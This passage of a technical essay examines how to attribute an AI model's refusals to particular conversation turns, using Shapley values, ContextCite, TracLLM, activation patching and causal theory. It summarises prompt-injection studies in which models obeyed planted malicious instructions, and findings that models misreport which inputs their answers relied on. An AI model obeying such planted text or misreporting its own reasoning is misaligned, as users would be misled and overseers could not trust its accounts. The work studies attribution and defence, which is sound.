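log-odds ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where d is the number of sources, zᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the source's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero.

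Favouring zeros makes sense if only a few sources matter, which was usually the case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They found that 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sources in news summaries, and at most 6 in answers from Wikipedia articles. The number of ablations needed grows with the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources, so 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences about the climate of Antarctica. Two of those sentences scored 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest score shown was 3.06.

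Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original response after removing the k highest-scoring sources. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation, across random ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probability of the original response. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

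In this method, each source could be a turn instead of a document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes dialogue history among the kinds of context that such methods can score.

The dog example is a hard case for it, though. Fitting the linear model to the refusal rates for all eight subsets, with no penalty, gives weights of 3.86 for turn 1, 0 for turn 2 and 3.51 for turn 3. These weights identify the right turns but describe the overlap badly. The fitted model predicts that removing turn 1 would lower the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.75, but the actual rate falls from 0.97 to 0.93.

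Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest testing the fit on held-out ablations, for instance with the linear datamodeling score. That score wouldn't detect the problem here, because the fitted model puts the subsets in the right order, from no turns to {3} to {1} to {1,3}, which gives a rank correlation of 1. The tester has to compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. The top-k drop is more informative if the tester tries more than one k. Here the drop is log 0.97 − log 0.93 = 0.04 for k = 1 and log 0.97 − log 0.02 = 3.88 for k = 2.

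### Refusal as a class of replies

ContextCite predicts the probability of the exact response the model gave, which is the wrong target for a refusal. Suppose the model refuses the dog question with "I can't help you make your neighbour's dog ill". If the tester removes the only turn that mentions a neighbour, that sentence becomes very unlikely, but the model may refuse just as often with "I won't help with harming an animal". The removed turn would then score highly because it affects the wording of the refusal, and the tester could mistake it for the reason the model refused.

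A short stock opening is less sensitive to such details, but it still misses some refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to measure refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On 11,000 prompts with labelled replies, this proxy accounted for about 88% of the refusals. Its AUROC was 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt had a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The proxy seems too crude to detect the effect of a single turn.

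*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of openings, including "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". This comes closer to measuring refusal in general, but the list also includes "No,", which could begin a good answer to "Can dogs eat grapes?" If one opening on a list is the beginning of another, the sum also counts some replies twice.

v(S) is the better target, with a judge labelling complete replies. But if all ten replies to a subset are refusals, the estimated log-odds are infinite. To avoid this, the tester can add 0.5 to both the refusal count and the answer count for each subset, so ten refusals out of ten give log(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0. The tester can instead fit a logistic regression to the individual labels, which needs no log-odds for each subset and works even with one reply per subset.

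Sampling also affects Shapley values. Suppose the tester adds turn 1 and then turn 3. The tester estimates v(1) as 0.95 when measuring turn 1's contribution, then samples again and gets 0.90 when measuring turn 3's. The contributions are then 0.93 and 0.07, which add up to 1.00 instead of 0.95, the difference between the refusal rates with both turns and with neither. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of handling this. Reusing one stored result for each subset guarantees that the values add up, but it can make the model look less random than it is. Sampling each subset repeatedly reduces the noise, but the values may still not add up if the tester draws new samples for each calculation. A tester who reuses stored results should still report how much the refusal rates vary.

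The most direct use of Shapley-based scores on refusals is at the level of words. Yuan and colleagues looked for trigger words in harmless prompts that models had refused, using feature ablation, a gradient method, and SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Their benchmark of 580 single prompts marks the words likely to cause a refusal. They then told the models to ignore the triggers, rephrased the prompts, or steered the models' attention. This substantially increased compliance with safe prompts on four Llama models, so the methods probably found at least some words that mattered. This doesn't show that the same methods would divide credit correctly among turns, which are longer than words and refer to one another.

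### Searching long histories

Random sampling requires many model calls when the history is very long, as in an agent's session with hundreds of messages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search in stages. The tester chooses a number K of texts to find, and the method divides the context into at most 2K groups. It scores each group as a unit, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each of those in half, and repeats until each remaining group contains one text. The number of model calls grows with the logarithm of the number of texts, whereas with plain Shapley sampling it grows in proportion to the number of texts.

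Any attribution method can supply the scores. By default, TracLLM takes the highest of three: the effect of showing a group alone, the effect of leaving it out, and a Shapley value estimated from 20 random orders. It also modifies the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, on the grounds that most orders provide little information about a text that matters only in combination with another. This makes it better at finding important texts, but the scores no longer divide credit. In the dog example, turns 1 and 3 would score 0.93 and 0.91, together nearly twice the effect of the whole history.

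To test the method, Wang, Zou and colleagues hid the same malicious instruction five times in documents averaging over 10,000 words. They cut each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Recall is the share of malicious passages that the method found. Documents often contained more than five malicious passages, because an instruction can straddle two.

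| Method | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.60 | 411 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.77 | 404 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.78 | 1,876 |

Leave-one-out does badly because four copies of the instruction remain after any one is removed. Estimating the same effects with less compute, as *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* does, wouldn't help, because the effects themselves are tiny.

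Showing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM here and took about a hundredth of the time, which supports the sufficiency view, at least when one text is enough. The method does much worse when two texts work together. Wang, Zou and colleagues also planted one passage giving Bob's favourite phrase and another instructing the model to output it. In the attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, showing passages alone found 14% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 95%. In a similar test with two misleading documents, the figures were 36% and 91%.

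The proof in *TracLLM*, which treats the output as simply present or absent, gives a reason to expect Shapley values to handle both situations. If any one of several texts is enough to produce the output, each adds 1 in the orders where it comes first among them. If all are necessary, each adds 1 in the orders where it comes last. Either way, its Shapley value is above zero. This holds for exact values, but estimates from a small sample of orders can be poor, as the result with 5 orders shows. These experiments all concern planted instructions and false information, not refusals. The search by stages would also save much less computation in a chat of 20 or 30 turns.

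### Credit for repeated context

Shapley values handle repetition by splitting the credit among the repeated turns. If five turns state the same harmful wish, and any one of them raises the refusal rate by 0.95, as much as all five together, each gets 0.19. A turn with a separate effect of 0.25 would rank above all five, although the wish matters far more. Leave-one-turn-out is worse, since it would score all five at about zero.

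Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, make repetition their main subject. They argue that many attribution methods reward frequency: if a prompt contains the same safety instruction five times, an explanation may give it roughly five times the importance, although the model's behaviour didn't change after the first copy. Their alternative, RISE, scores each unit of context by its conditional mutual information with the output,

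I(Cᵢ ; T | all other units)

where Cᵢ is the unit and T is the model's next-word distribution. This is how much the unit reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest of the context. RISE then divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

The definition prevents a repeated instruction from gaining credit, but it also takes credit away from the original. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, because each adds no information once the other is known. If turn 3 repeated turn 1 word for word, RISE would give neither turn any credit for the refusal, which is the same failure as leave-one-turn-out. Sengupta and colleagues also claim that adding redundant context leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. That can't be true for an exact copy, since by their own proof the original's score would fall to zero.

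The experiments don't show whether RISE works better in practice. In 30 tests on GPT-2 with overlapping passages, removing the units that RISE ranked highest lowered the answer's log-probability by 3.79 more than removing those it ranked lowest. Leave-one-out also scored 3.79, and the two methods matched to four decimal places on the other measure, so they may have been the same calculation. Sengupta and colleagues also measured how much credit is split across duplicates, where lower is better. One table gives 0.50 for RISE and 0.29 for attention, but another gives 0.07 for RISE under duplication.

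In one of the paper's examples, leave-one-out gave 92% of the credit to the question itself, since a model can hardly answer without one. This example has less bearing on refusals because refusal tests never remove the final request. The paper's comparisons between models used GPT-2 and OPT-125M on a reading-comprehension dataset. Both models are small and old, neither is a safety-trained chat assistant, and none of the tests measured refusals.

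A simpler remedy is to treat turns that repeat each other as one unit. In the dog example, turns 1 and 3 as a single unit have a Shapley value of 0.95, and turn 2 still has 0. The tester has to find the repetition first, and one way is to look for pairs of turns with strongly negative interactions.

### What the average describes

One objection to averaging over many subsets is that the user in a disputed refusal had one particular conversation, and most subsets of it have gaps. The missing turns may change the reply by making the rest incoherent. This problem is greater for ContextCite's sampling than for Shapley values. If each of 20 turns is kept with probability one half, 88% of the samples contain between 7 and 13 turns, and only about 0.02% contain 18 or more. The scores therefore provide almost no direct evidence about how the model responds to the nearly complete conversation.

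An average can also hide opposing effects. In the earlier conversation with the contradictory excuses, turn 2 says that the wish to make the dog ill was a line from a novel. Adding turn 2 to turn 1 lowers the refusal rate by 0.75, but adding it to turns 1 and 3 raises the rate by 0.77. Its Shapley value of 0.137 suggests a mild tendency to cause refusals, although its effect is not close to 0.137 for any subset.

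Defenders can reply that any method that gives each turn a single score depends on a choice of subsets. Leave-one-turn-out puts all its weight on the full history, so it misses repeated wishes. Shapley values give equal weight to histories of every size, so with 20 turns, one-twentieth of the weight falls on adding a turn to an otherwise complete history and one-twentieth on adding it to an empty one. A tester who cares mainly about the actual conversation can give more weight to subsets close to it, as LIME does. Testers can also group turns that refer to one another into one unit, which removes many of the incoherent subsets. The units' Shapley values still add up to v(N) − v(none).

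The reply is strongest when partial histories occur in practice, as they do when software drops or summarises old turns. In a dispute over one refusal, the objection seems stronger, and the average is more useful for deciding what to test next. If a report gave the range for turn 2 of the contradictory conversation (−0.75 to 0.77) as well as its average (0.137), an auditor would know to compare the results with and without turn 3.

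## Evidence from inside the model and from its own account

Every test described so far changes the conversation and counts refusals. Suppose a user mentions their nationality early in a chat, later says they want to make a neighbour's dog ill, and then asks which foods are toxic to dogs. The model refuses, and the user suspects that their nationality counted against them. A tester deletes the nationality and finds that the model refuses just as often. This shows that the model would have refused anyway, but it may still have used the nationality as well as the stated wish to harm the dog. On a fourth view of dependence, reliance, the user's complaint is that the model's computation used their nationality in the original conversation. The deletion test shows what would change in a different conversation.

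The best argument for this view is that two models could refuse at the same rate for every subset of turns and still work differently. In the main dog example, where turns 1 and 3 both state the wish, one model might combine the two statements and another might use only the latest one still in the conversation. If their refusal rates matched, removing turns could not distinguish them, and a tester would have to measure or change something inside the models, which usually requires access to their weights.

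### Two paths from a turn to the reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a long list of numbers. Attention lets a token's state take in information from the states of earlier tokens. The model uses the state of the last token in the prompt to pick the first word of its reply.

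Turn 1 can therefore affect a refusal directly, if the last prompt token and the reply tokens attend to the words of turn 1. It can also affect the refusal indirectly, through turn 2. The tokens of turn 2 attended to turn 1 when the model processed them, so their states may contain information about the wish even if the text of turn 2 never mentions it. The reply tokens can then get that information by attending to turn 2.

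| Change to the dog conversation | Direct path from turn 1 | Paths through later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the last prompt token and the reply from attending to turn 1 | Closed | Open |
| Stop every later token from attending to turn 1 | Closed | Closed |
| Delete turn 1 and process the rest again | Closed | Closed, and later tokens also change position |

Deleting the text of turn 1 removes its whole effect on the reply, while the mask in the first row removes only its direct effect. If the model still refuses under the mask but stops refusing when the tester deletes the turn, turn 1 probably affects the reply through later tokens.

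Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, used a mask like the one in the first row to make models answer questions from their written reasoning instead of directly from the question. The share of attention that position i gives to position j is

exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ)

where A is a raw attention score. Setting Aᵢⱼ to −∞ for every answer position i and question position j makes that share exactly zero. The answer can then depend on the question only through the states of the reasoning tokens. Those states formed while the question was visible, so they may still contain information from it, which would not be the case if the software had deleted the question and recomputed them.

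A test on Llama-3.1-8B compared the two approaches by keeping the written reasoning fixed, swapping in a different question, and counting how often the answer changed. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset, the answer changed 0.2% of the time with masking and 20.2% with deletion. The 20.2% is strange because a deleted question can't influence an answer, so something else must have changed along with the question, perhaps the answer options, which the masking method leaves visible. The comparison shows that masking and deletion aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't explain why their results differ, and it didn't involve refusals.

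### When the reply can no longer attend to the source

Longer conversations give better evidence about the indirect path. In *When Attention Closes*, Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) put five facts in a system prompt and asked four models about them at intervals over 50 turns. They measured the share of each reply's attention that went to the facts, averaged over all layers and attention heads (the units that compute attention). This share fell by 27% to 48% over the conversation, but three of the models still recalled every fact at turn 50. A low attention score for an early turn is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

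Next, they limited each token to attending to the 4,096 tokens before it. Starting between turns 19 and 23, depending on the model, replies could no longer attend to any of the system prompt. A separate test replaced the facts with five customer-service policies, and judges rated whether the replies complied.

| Model | Facts recalled at turn 50, full attention | Facts recalled, limited attention | Policy compliance, full attention | Policy compliance, limited attention |
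|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 45.2% | 60.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 6.0% | 43.7% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 19.2% | 56.0% | 42.7% |

Direct access clearly mattered for the facts. But Mistral's recall stayed near 100% until turn 35, twelve turns after the direct path had closed, so the facts must have reached its replies some other way. The states of later tokens could have carried them, as could the model's earlier replies, which repeated the facts each time it was asked. Llama's steady policy compliance is also ambiguous, because the model may have carried the rules forward or may behave that way without them.

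Llama and Qwen were never trained with limited attention, so some of their failures may come from the unfamiliar mask. None of the tasks measured refusals. For an auditor, the lesson is that a refusal can persist when turn 1 is masked and still depend on turn 1.

### Information the model holds and information it uses

Dongre and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the model's state just before its reply whether it would recall the facts. At the best layer of each model, the probes had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It would be natural to conclude that the model was using whatever the probe had detected. Activation patching is a way to check:

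1. Run the model on one conversation and save its states at chosen tokens and layers.
2. Run it on a second conversation, and overwrite the states at the matching places with the saved ones.
3. See whether the second reply becomes more like the first.

They patched states from conversations in which Mistral had recalled the facts into 30 similar conversations in which it had failed. As a control, they patched in states from successful conversations about different facts. With one layer patched, the matching states restored recall in no more conversations than the control states did. With eleven layers patched, the advantage was 3 or 7 percentage points, depending on how the model sampled its words, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. A test with 30 pairs could easily miss a modest effect, and the patch covered only one token position. Still, using a probe to find "this user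 wants to harm a dog" in the state before a refusal doesn't show that the refusal depended on that information.

To study a refusal, a tester could run a version of the dog conversation with a harmless turn 1, save the model's internal states, and copy them into the original run. Copying only the states of later tokens, while leaving turn 1 unchanged, would test the indirect path. This method avoids cutting text from the conversation, but a patched run is also unusual because its states come from two different conversations.

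*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) applied patching directly to refusals, although in single requests rather than conversations. The study compared three forms of a message containing an objectionable claim. The first asserted the claim, the second turned it into a question, and the third followed the question with "Yes", which endorses the claim again. Across 108 matched sets, an open-weight 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes". Adding "Yes" thus restored only about half of the refusals lost when the claim became a question.

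In 13 sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. Its replies to the third form all endorsed the original claim, so it hadn't missed the "Yes". When Xu and colleagues copied the states from the end of the refused statement into the run on the third form, the model refused in 12 of the 13. This is partly expected, because the reply then starts from nearly the same states as the refused one. In a narrower and more informative patch, they separated out the part of the difference that lay along the original change from statement to question. Restoring only that part brought back 11 refusals, and restoring the rest brought back none. The "Yes" had restored the message's original meaning without fully undoing the question's effect on the model's internal state.

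They also found that where a change appears in the text can be a poor guide to where the model stores its effect. In seven other cases, copying states at the punctuation mark that separated a question from a statement had no effect on refusals. Copying all the states from that mark to the end of the prompt changed all seven outcomes, and the same thing happened in a second set of seven. By the layers tested, the effect no longer depended on that mark's state alone.

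These sets are small, selected and from one model, but they fit Shnaidman's finding that a user's retraction seldom restored a model's normal behaviour. In both studies, a later message reversed the meaning of an earlier one without fully reversing its effect. A tester who infers the cause of a refusal from what the user ended up saying may therefore get it wrong.

### When the effect passes through written reasoning

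In models that write a reasoning trace before they reply, an earlier turn can also affect the refusal by changing the trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied how much the trace matters, using 1,946 single prompts and four open models. For each prompt, they sampled five traces and five replies from each trace, and scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

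If a prompt has two traces, and every reply after one scores 0 while every reply after the other scores 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall and 0 within each trace. Many prompts came close to this pattern, and fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003.

If replies from the same trace nearly always agree, ten replies from one trace contain little more information than one. A tester who wants 100 replies per condition should sample one reply from each of 100 traces rather than ten replies from each of ten traces.

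Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the outcome was settled by cutting traces off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and having the model complete each prefix ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome varied a lot between traces but hardly at all within them. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), the variation often dropped sharply after the first sentence. On one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the results are weak evidence of how often traces decide refusals in general. The experiments also used only one automated judge and no multi-turn conversations.

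The same method could show the effect of an earlier turn. In another invented version of the dog conversation, the user states the wish only in turn 1, and the model mentions it in its trace before refusing. A tester can vary the turn and the trace separately.

| | Trace written with turn 1 visible | Trace written without turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Turn 1 removed | 0.94 | 0.02 |

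Removing turn 1 but keeping the original trace lowers the refusal rate by only 0.03, because the trace still mentions the wish. Removing the turn and having the model write a new trace lowers it by 0.95. A tester who reported only the first figure would conclude that turn 1 hardly mattered, even though it produced the trace that led to the refusal. The direct effect is larger with a trace written without turn 1, where including the turn in the prompt raises the refusal rate by 0.28.

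The tester could then resample from successive prefixes to see whether the refusal rate jumps at the sentence that mentions the wish. If it jumps earlier, that sentence may only describe a refusal that was already settled. This test requires a raw trace that can be cut and continued, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Different components that produce the same refusal

Work on model weights gives some reason to doubt that the fourth view yields a single answer, even though only one computation took place. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (*Faithfulness to Refusal*, 2026) tested methods that score small groups of weights by their importance to a behaviour. To check the scores, they switched off the highest-scoring groups and measured whether the model refused harmful requests more often. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between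 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests.

Two of the best methods chose largely different weights. Only about 6% to 11% of the groups in one method's top 1% were also in the other's (the groups both chose made up 3% to 6% of those either chose), yet switching off either set produced refusals. The choice of groups still mattered. For requests involving hate, switching off the groups one method chose gave a refusal rate of 81.4%, compared with an average of 27.4% for the same number of random groups in each layer. For medical requests, the rates were 76.8% and 0.3%.

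Eswar and colleagues claim that their sets of weights are sufficient and specific, but explicitly do not claim that they are necessary or unique. A method that picks out one set of weights may have found one of many, just as a method that returned only {1} in the main dog example would have found one of two turns that are each enough on their own.

The parallel is limited because the experiment created new refusals by damaging the model, so it doesn't show which weights the undamaged model uses when it refuses. The damage also affected other behavior. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and at the settings needed for medical and legal requests the model lost much of its general ability. A defender of the fourth view can reasonably say that a refusal can have several possible routes and still have only one actual route, but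 finding components that can produce a refusal doesn't identify the route that did.

### Asking the model

The easiest approach is to ask the model which turn its refusal relied on. This takes one extra message and no access to the weights. But the model can name a plausible turn, as a person reading the transcript could, even if that turn had no effect on the refusal.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested such reports on factual questions with extra information, such as a user's suggested answer. To check whether the information mattered, they removed it and had the model answer four more times. If the original answer matched the suggestion and at most one of the four new answers did, they labelled the suggestion influential. If the original answer didn't match, or at least three of the new ones did, they labelled it non-influential. They left the remaining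 cases unscored.

Eleven frontier models ended their answers with a line naming what they had relied on. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on suggestions that had changed the answer and those that had not, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that had not.

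The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own outputs, keeps the reasoning and the answer, and replaces the final line with one that matches the removal test. The model then trains on the corrected outputs. The table gives balanced accuracy on user suggestions, first for all answers and then for answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
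|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the harder test. Over all answers, a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, even though it uses no information about what the model would have answered without the suggestion. On answers that match the suggestion, that rule is at chance and the trained models score well above it. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Another version learned to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, which scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50, so that training wouldn't have helped an auditor who can read only the final reply.

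These experiments used trivia, exam questions and common misconceptions, and none tested refusals. A tester could easily adapt the labels by comparing whether the model refuses instead of comparing its answers. It is less clear whether the reports would be as accurate, because a conversation contains many competing turns. With two conflicting pieces of information, the trained models' balanced accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.79. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone also lowered its balanced accuracy in reporting the influence of tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. A model trained to report on user messages might similarly overlook its own earlier refusals. Refusals that depend on earlier context may also be too rare in the training data to learn from, as in *Introspective Coupling*.

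Even an accurate report of this kind would not answer the fourth view's question. Zhou, Sang and colleagues write that "Influence measures dependence, not internal reliance", and they count information as non-influential if it merely reinforces an answer. In the main dog example, the model still refuses 93% of the time without turn 1 and 95% of the time without turn 3. At least three of four new replies would therefore be refusals about 97% of the time without turn 1 and 99% of the time without turn 3. The removal test would almost always label both turns non-influential, and a model that had learned the labels perfectly would report that its refusal did not rely on any earlier turn.

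## When a sufficient subset is not what the refusal relied on

In the main dog example, turn 1 alone reproduces the refusal 95% of the time, yet removing turn 1 changes almost nothing. The two results look contradictory, but they are measurements of the same kind. Removing a subset S leaves the other turns, and those turns are a subset too. If R is the set of all turns outside S, then

comprehensiveness of S = v(N) − v(N without S) = v(N) − v(R) = sufficiency gap of R

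For turn 1, R is {2,3}, so both quantities equal 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04. A sufficient subset therefore fails the removal test exactly when the rest of the conversation is also sufficient.

People can accept the same refusal rates and still disagree about the role of turn 1. On the sufficiency view, turn 1 still explains the refusal. On the counterfactual view, the refusal didn't depend on turn 1. Someone who cares about the model's computation would say that the refusal rates don't settle the question.

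One compromise is to require both properties. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes a combined score, which for refusals would be

α × |v(N) − v(S)| + (1 − α) × |v(N without S) − v(none)|

where α is between 0 and 1 and lower scores are better. With α = 0.5, {1} scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.465, while {1,3} scores 0. The score picks the right pair here, but it doesn't explain why {1} failed, and a good score can still mislead. In the conversation with the novel and the exam, {1} scores only 0.03, although the refusal also needed the two contradictory excuses in turns 2 and 3. A tester has to know which situation produced the numbers.

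### Two turns that are each enough

The refusal of the repeated wish is overdetermined, meaning that two or more turns are each enough to produce it. Reporting {1} is accurate, but a reader will probably expect the refusal to disappear without turn 1, when it would still occur 93% of the time. To detect this, the tester removes S, looks for another sufficient subset among the remaining turns, and then removes both. Here, removing S lowers the refusal rate from 0.97 to 0.93, and removing both subsets lowers it to 0.02.

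If there are more than two sufficient subsets, the tester has to remove something from each one. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* cites Ignatiev and colleagues' proof of this for models that can be written as logical rules. In these models, each minimal set of features whose change alters the prediction contains at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set.

A study of unsafe replies, rather than refusals, gives some indirect evidence of how often single changes fail. Subramanian and colleagues replaced short spans of user text in 1,217 conversations that had ended unsafely. In 579 of them (48%), no single replacement lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.25. Redundancy could explain many of these cases, but so could incorrect labels. Two human annotators checked some of these 579 conversations, and both confirmed the unsafe outcome in only 41.9% of those they checked, compared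 with 84.2% of the checked conversations where a replacement had a strong effect.

Philosophers and lawyers faced the same problem long before language models existed. The usual "but-for" test counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Neither match passes the test, so by that standard neither arsonist caused the fire.

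Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, avoid this conclusion by running the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a situation in which some other facts are different. If the only variables are the turns and the refusal, their definition comes to this:

1. The turn was in the conversation, and the model refused.
2. There is some change to the other turns under which (a) removing the turn stops the refusal, and (b) keeping the turn preserves the refusal, even if the tester undoes any part of the change.
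3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The definition treats outcomes as certain, so we count a refusal rate above one half as a refusal. For turn 1, the contingency is that turn 3 is absent. Removing turn 1 as well lowers the rate to 0.02, so the model no longer refuses. If turn 1 stays, the rate is 0.95 without turn 3 and 0.97 with it, so the model still refuses in both cases. Turn 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is turn 3. Turn 2 is not a cause, because it doesn't change the rate under any contingency.

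*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows fewer contingencies. The tester may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Turn 3 was present, so it has to stay when the tester removes turn 1, and the model still refuses. The refusal stops only when both turns are removed, so {1,3} is a joint cause and each turn is part of it.

| Conversation | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern's modified definition |
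|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wish (either turn is enough) | No single turn | Turn 1 and turn 3, separately | {1,3} as one cause |
| Gap in the fence (both turns necessary) | Turn 1 and turn 2, separately | Turn 1 and turn 2, separately | Turn 1 and turn 2, separately |

Unlike Shapley values, the modified definition tells these two conversations apart, which gives it an advantage for refusals. It also needs no new measurements. When the only variables are recorded turns, the causes it identifies are the smallest sets of turns whose removal stops the refusal.

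### A turn that takes over when another is gone

Now suppose turn 3 produces the refusal whenever it is present, and turn 1 has an effect only when turn 3 is absent, a case called preemption. {1} still has a sufficiency gap of 0.02, but the refusal in the full conversation didn't rely on it.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test doesn't count her throw as a cause. If we apply the test while supposing that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw wrongly counts as a cause too.

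The solution is to add variables for the intermediate events, namely whether each rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it. Under Halpern's modified definition, if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No fact that we could hold fixed would make the bottle's shattering depend on Billy's throw.

The steps between a conversation and the refusal happen inside the model, so a tester with access to the weights could examine them with activation patching. The tester would save the activations that carry turn 1's contribution in the full conversation, then insert them into a run where a neutral turn of the same length replaces turn 3.

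If turn 1 contributed nothing in the original run, the saved states will contain nothing that leads to a refusal. The rates below are invented, on the assumption that the neutral replacement works as well as deletion.

| Test | Turn 1 preempted by turn 3 | Both turns contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Turn 1 replaced | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Turn 3 replaced | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Turn 3 replaced, turn 1's contribution held at its original value | 0.03 | 0.94 |

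Only the last row separates the two cases, but it is also the hardest to measure because the tester has to find the right states. Xu and colleagues' experiments with punctuation marks showed that the effect of some text may not stay where the text appears, so a tester who saves too few states may conclude that turn 1 was preempted when it wasn't, or the reverse.

Even in theory, the choice of variables affects what counts as a cause. Halpern considers a forest fire with two sufficient causes, lightning and a dropped match. In the simplest model, they form one joint cause. Adding a variable for "the match alone started the fire" makes lightning a cause by itself and leaves the match with no role. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model, and they regard this as a virtue because people can then argue about which model is better. An auditor of a disputed refusal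 should therefore name the internal variables as well as the turns.

Most auditors can't run the last test, so they need a default assumption. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence of preemption. Without such evidence, an auditor who knows that turns 1 and 3 are each sufficient for the refusal should report both.

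Dyrkolbotn also shows that whether something counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives the tester allows. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's modified definition, Jane doesn't count as a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given nothing, but Jane does count if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, even though neither woman did anything different.

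The same thing can happen with refusals. Suppose turn 1 only hints at harming the dog, turn 3 states the wish outright, and the refusal rate is 0.97. Deleting turn 3 lowers the rate to 0.10, so turn 3 seems to be the whole explanation. But if the tester softens turn 3 to another hint, the rate is 0.85 with turn 1 and 0.10 without it, so turn 1 matters when turn 3 is only a hint. A tester who reports that a turn made no difference should also report which versions of the other turns they tried.

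### Redundancy inside neural networks

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these problems bias research on how neural networks work internally. Researchers usually disable one component at a time and keep the ones that change the output when disabled. But networks contain a lot of redundancy, which is partly why people can prune them or train smaller copies without losing much performance. If each of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum on its own, disabling either has little effect, and researchers may discard both.

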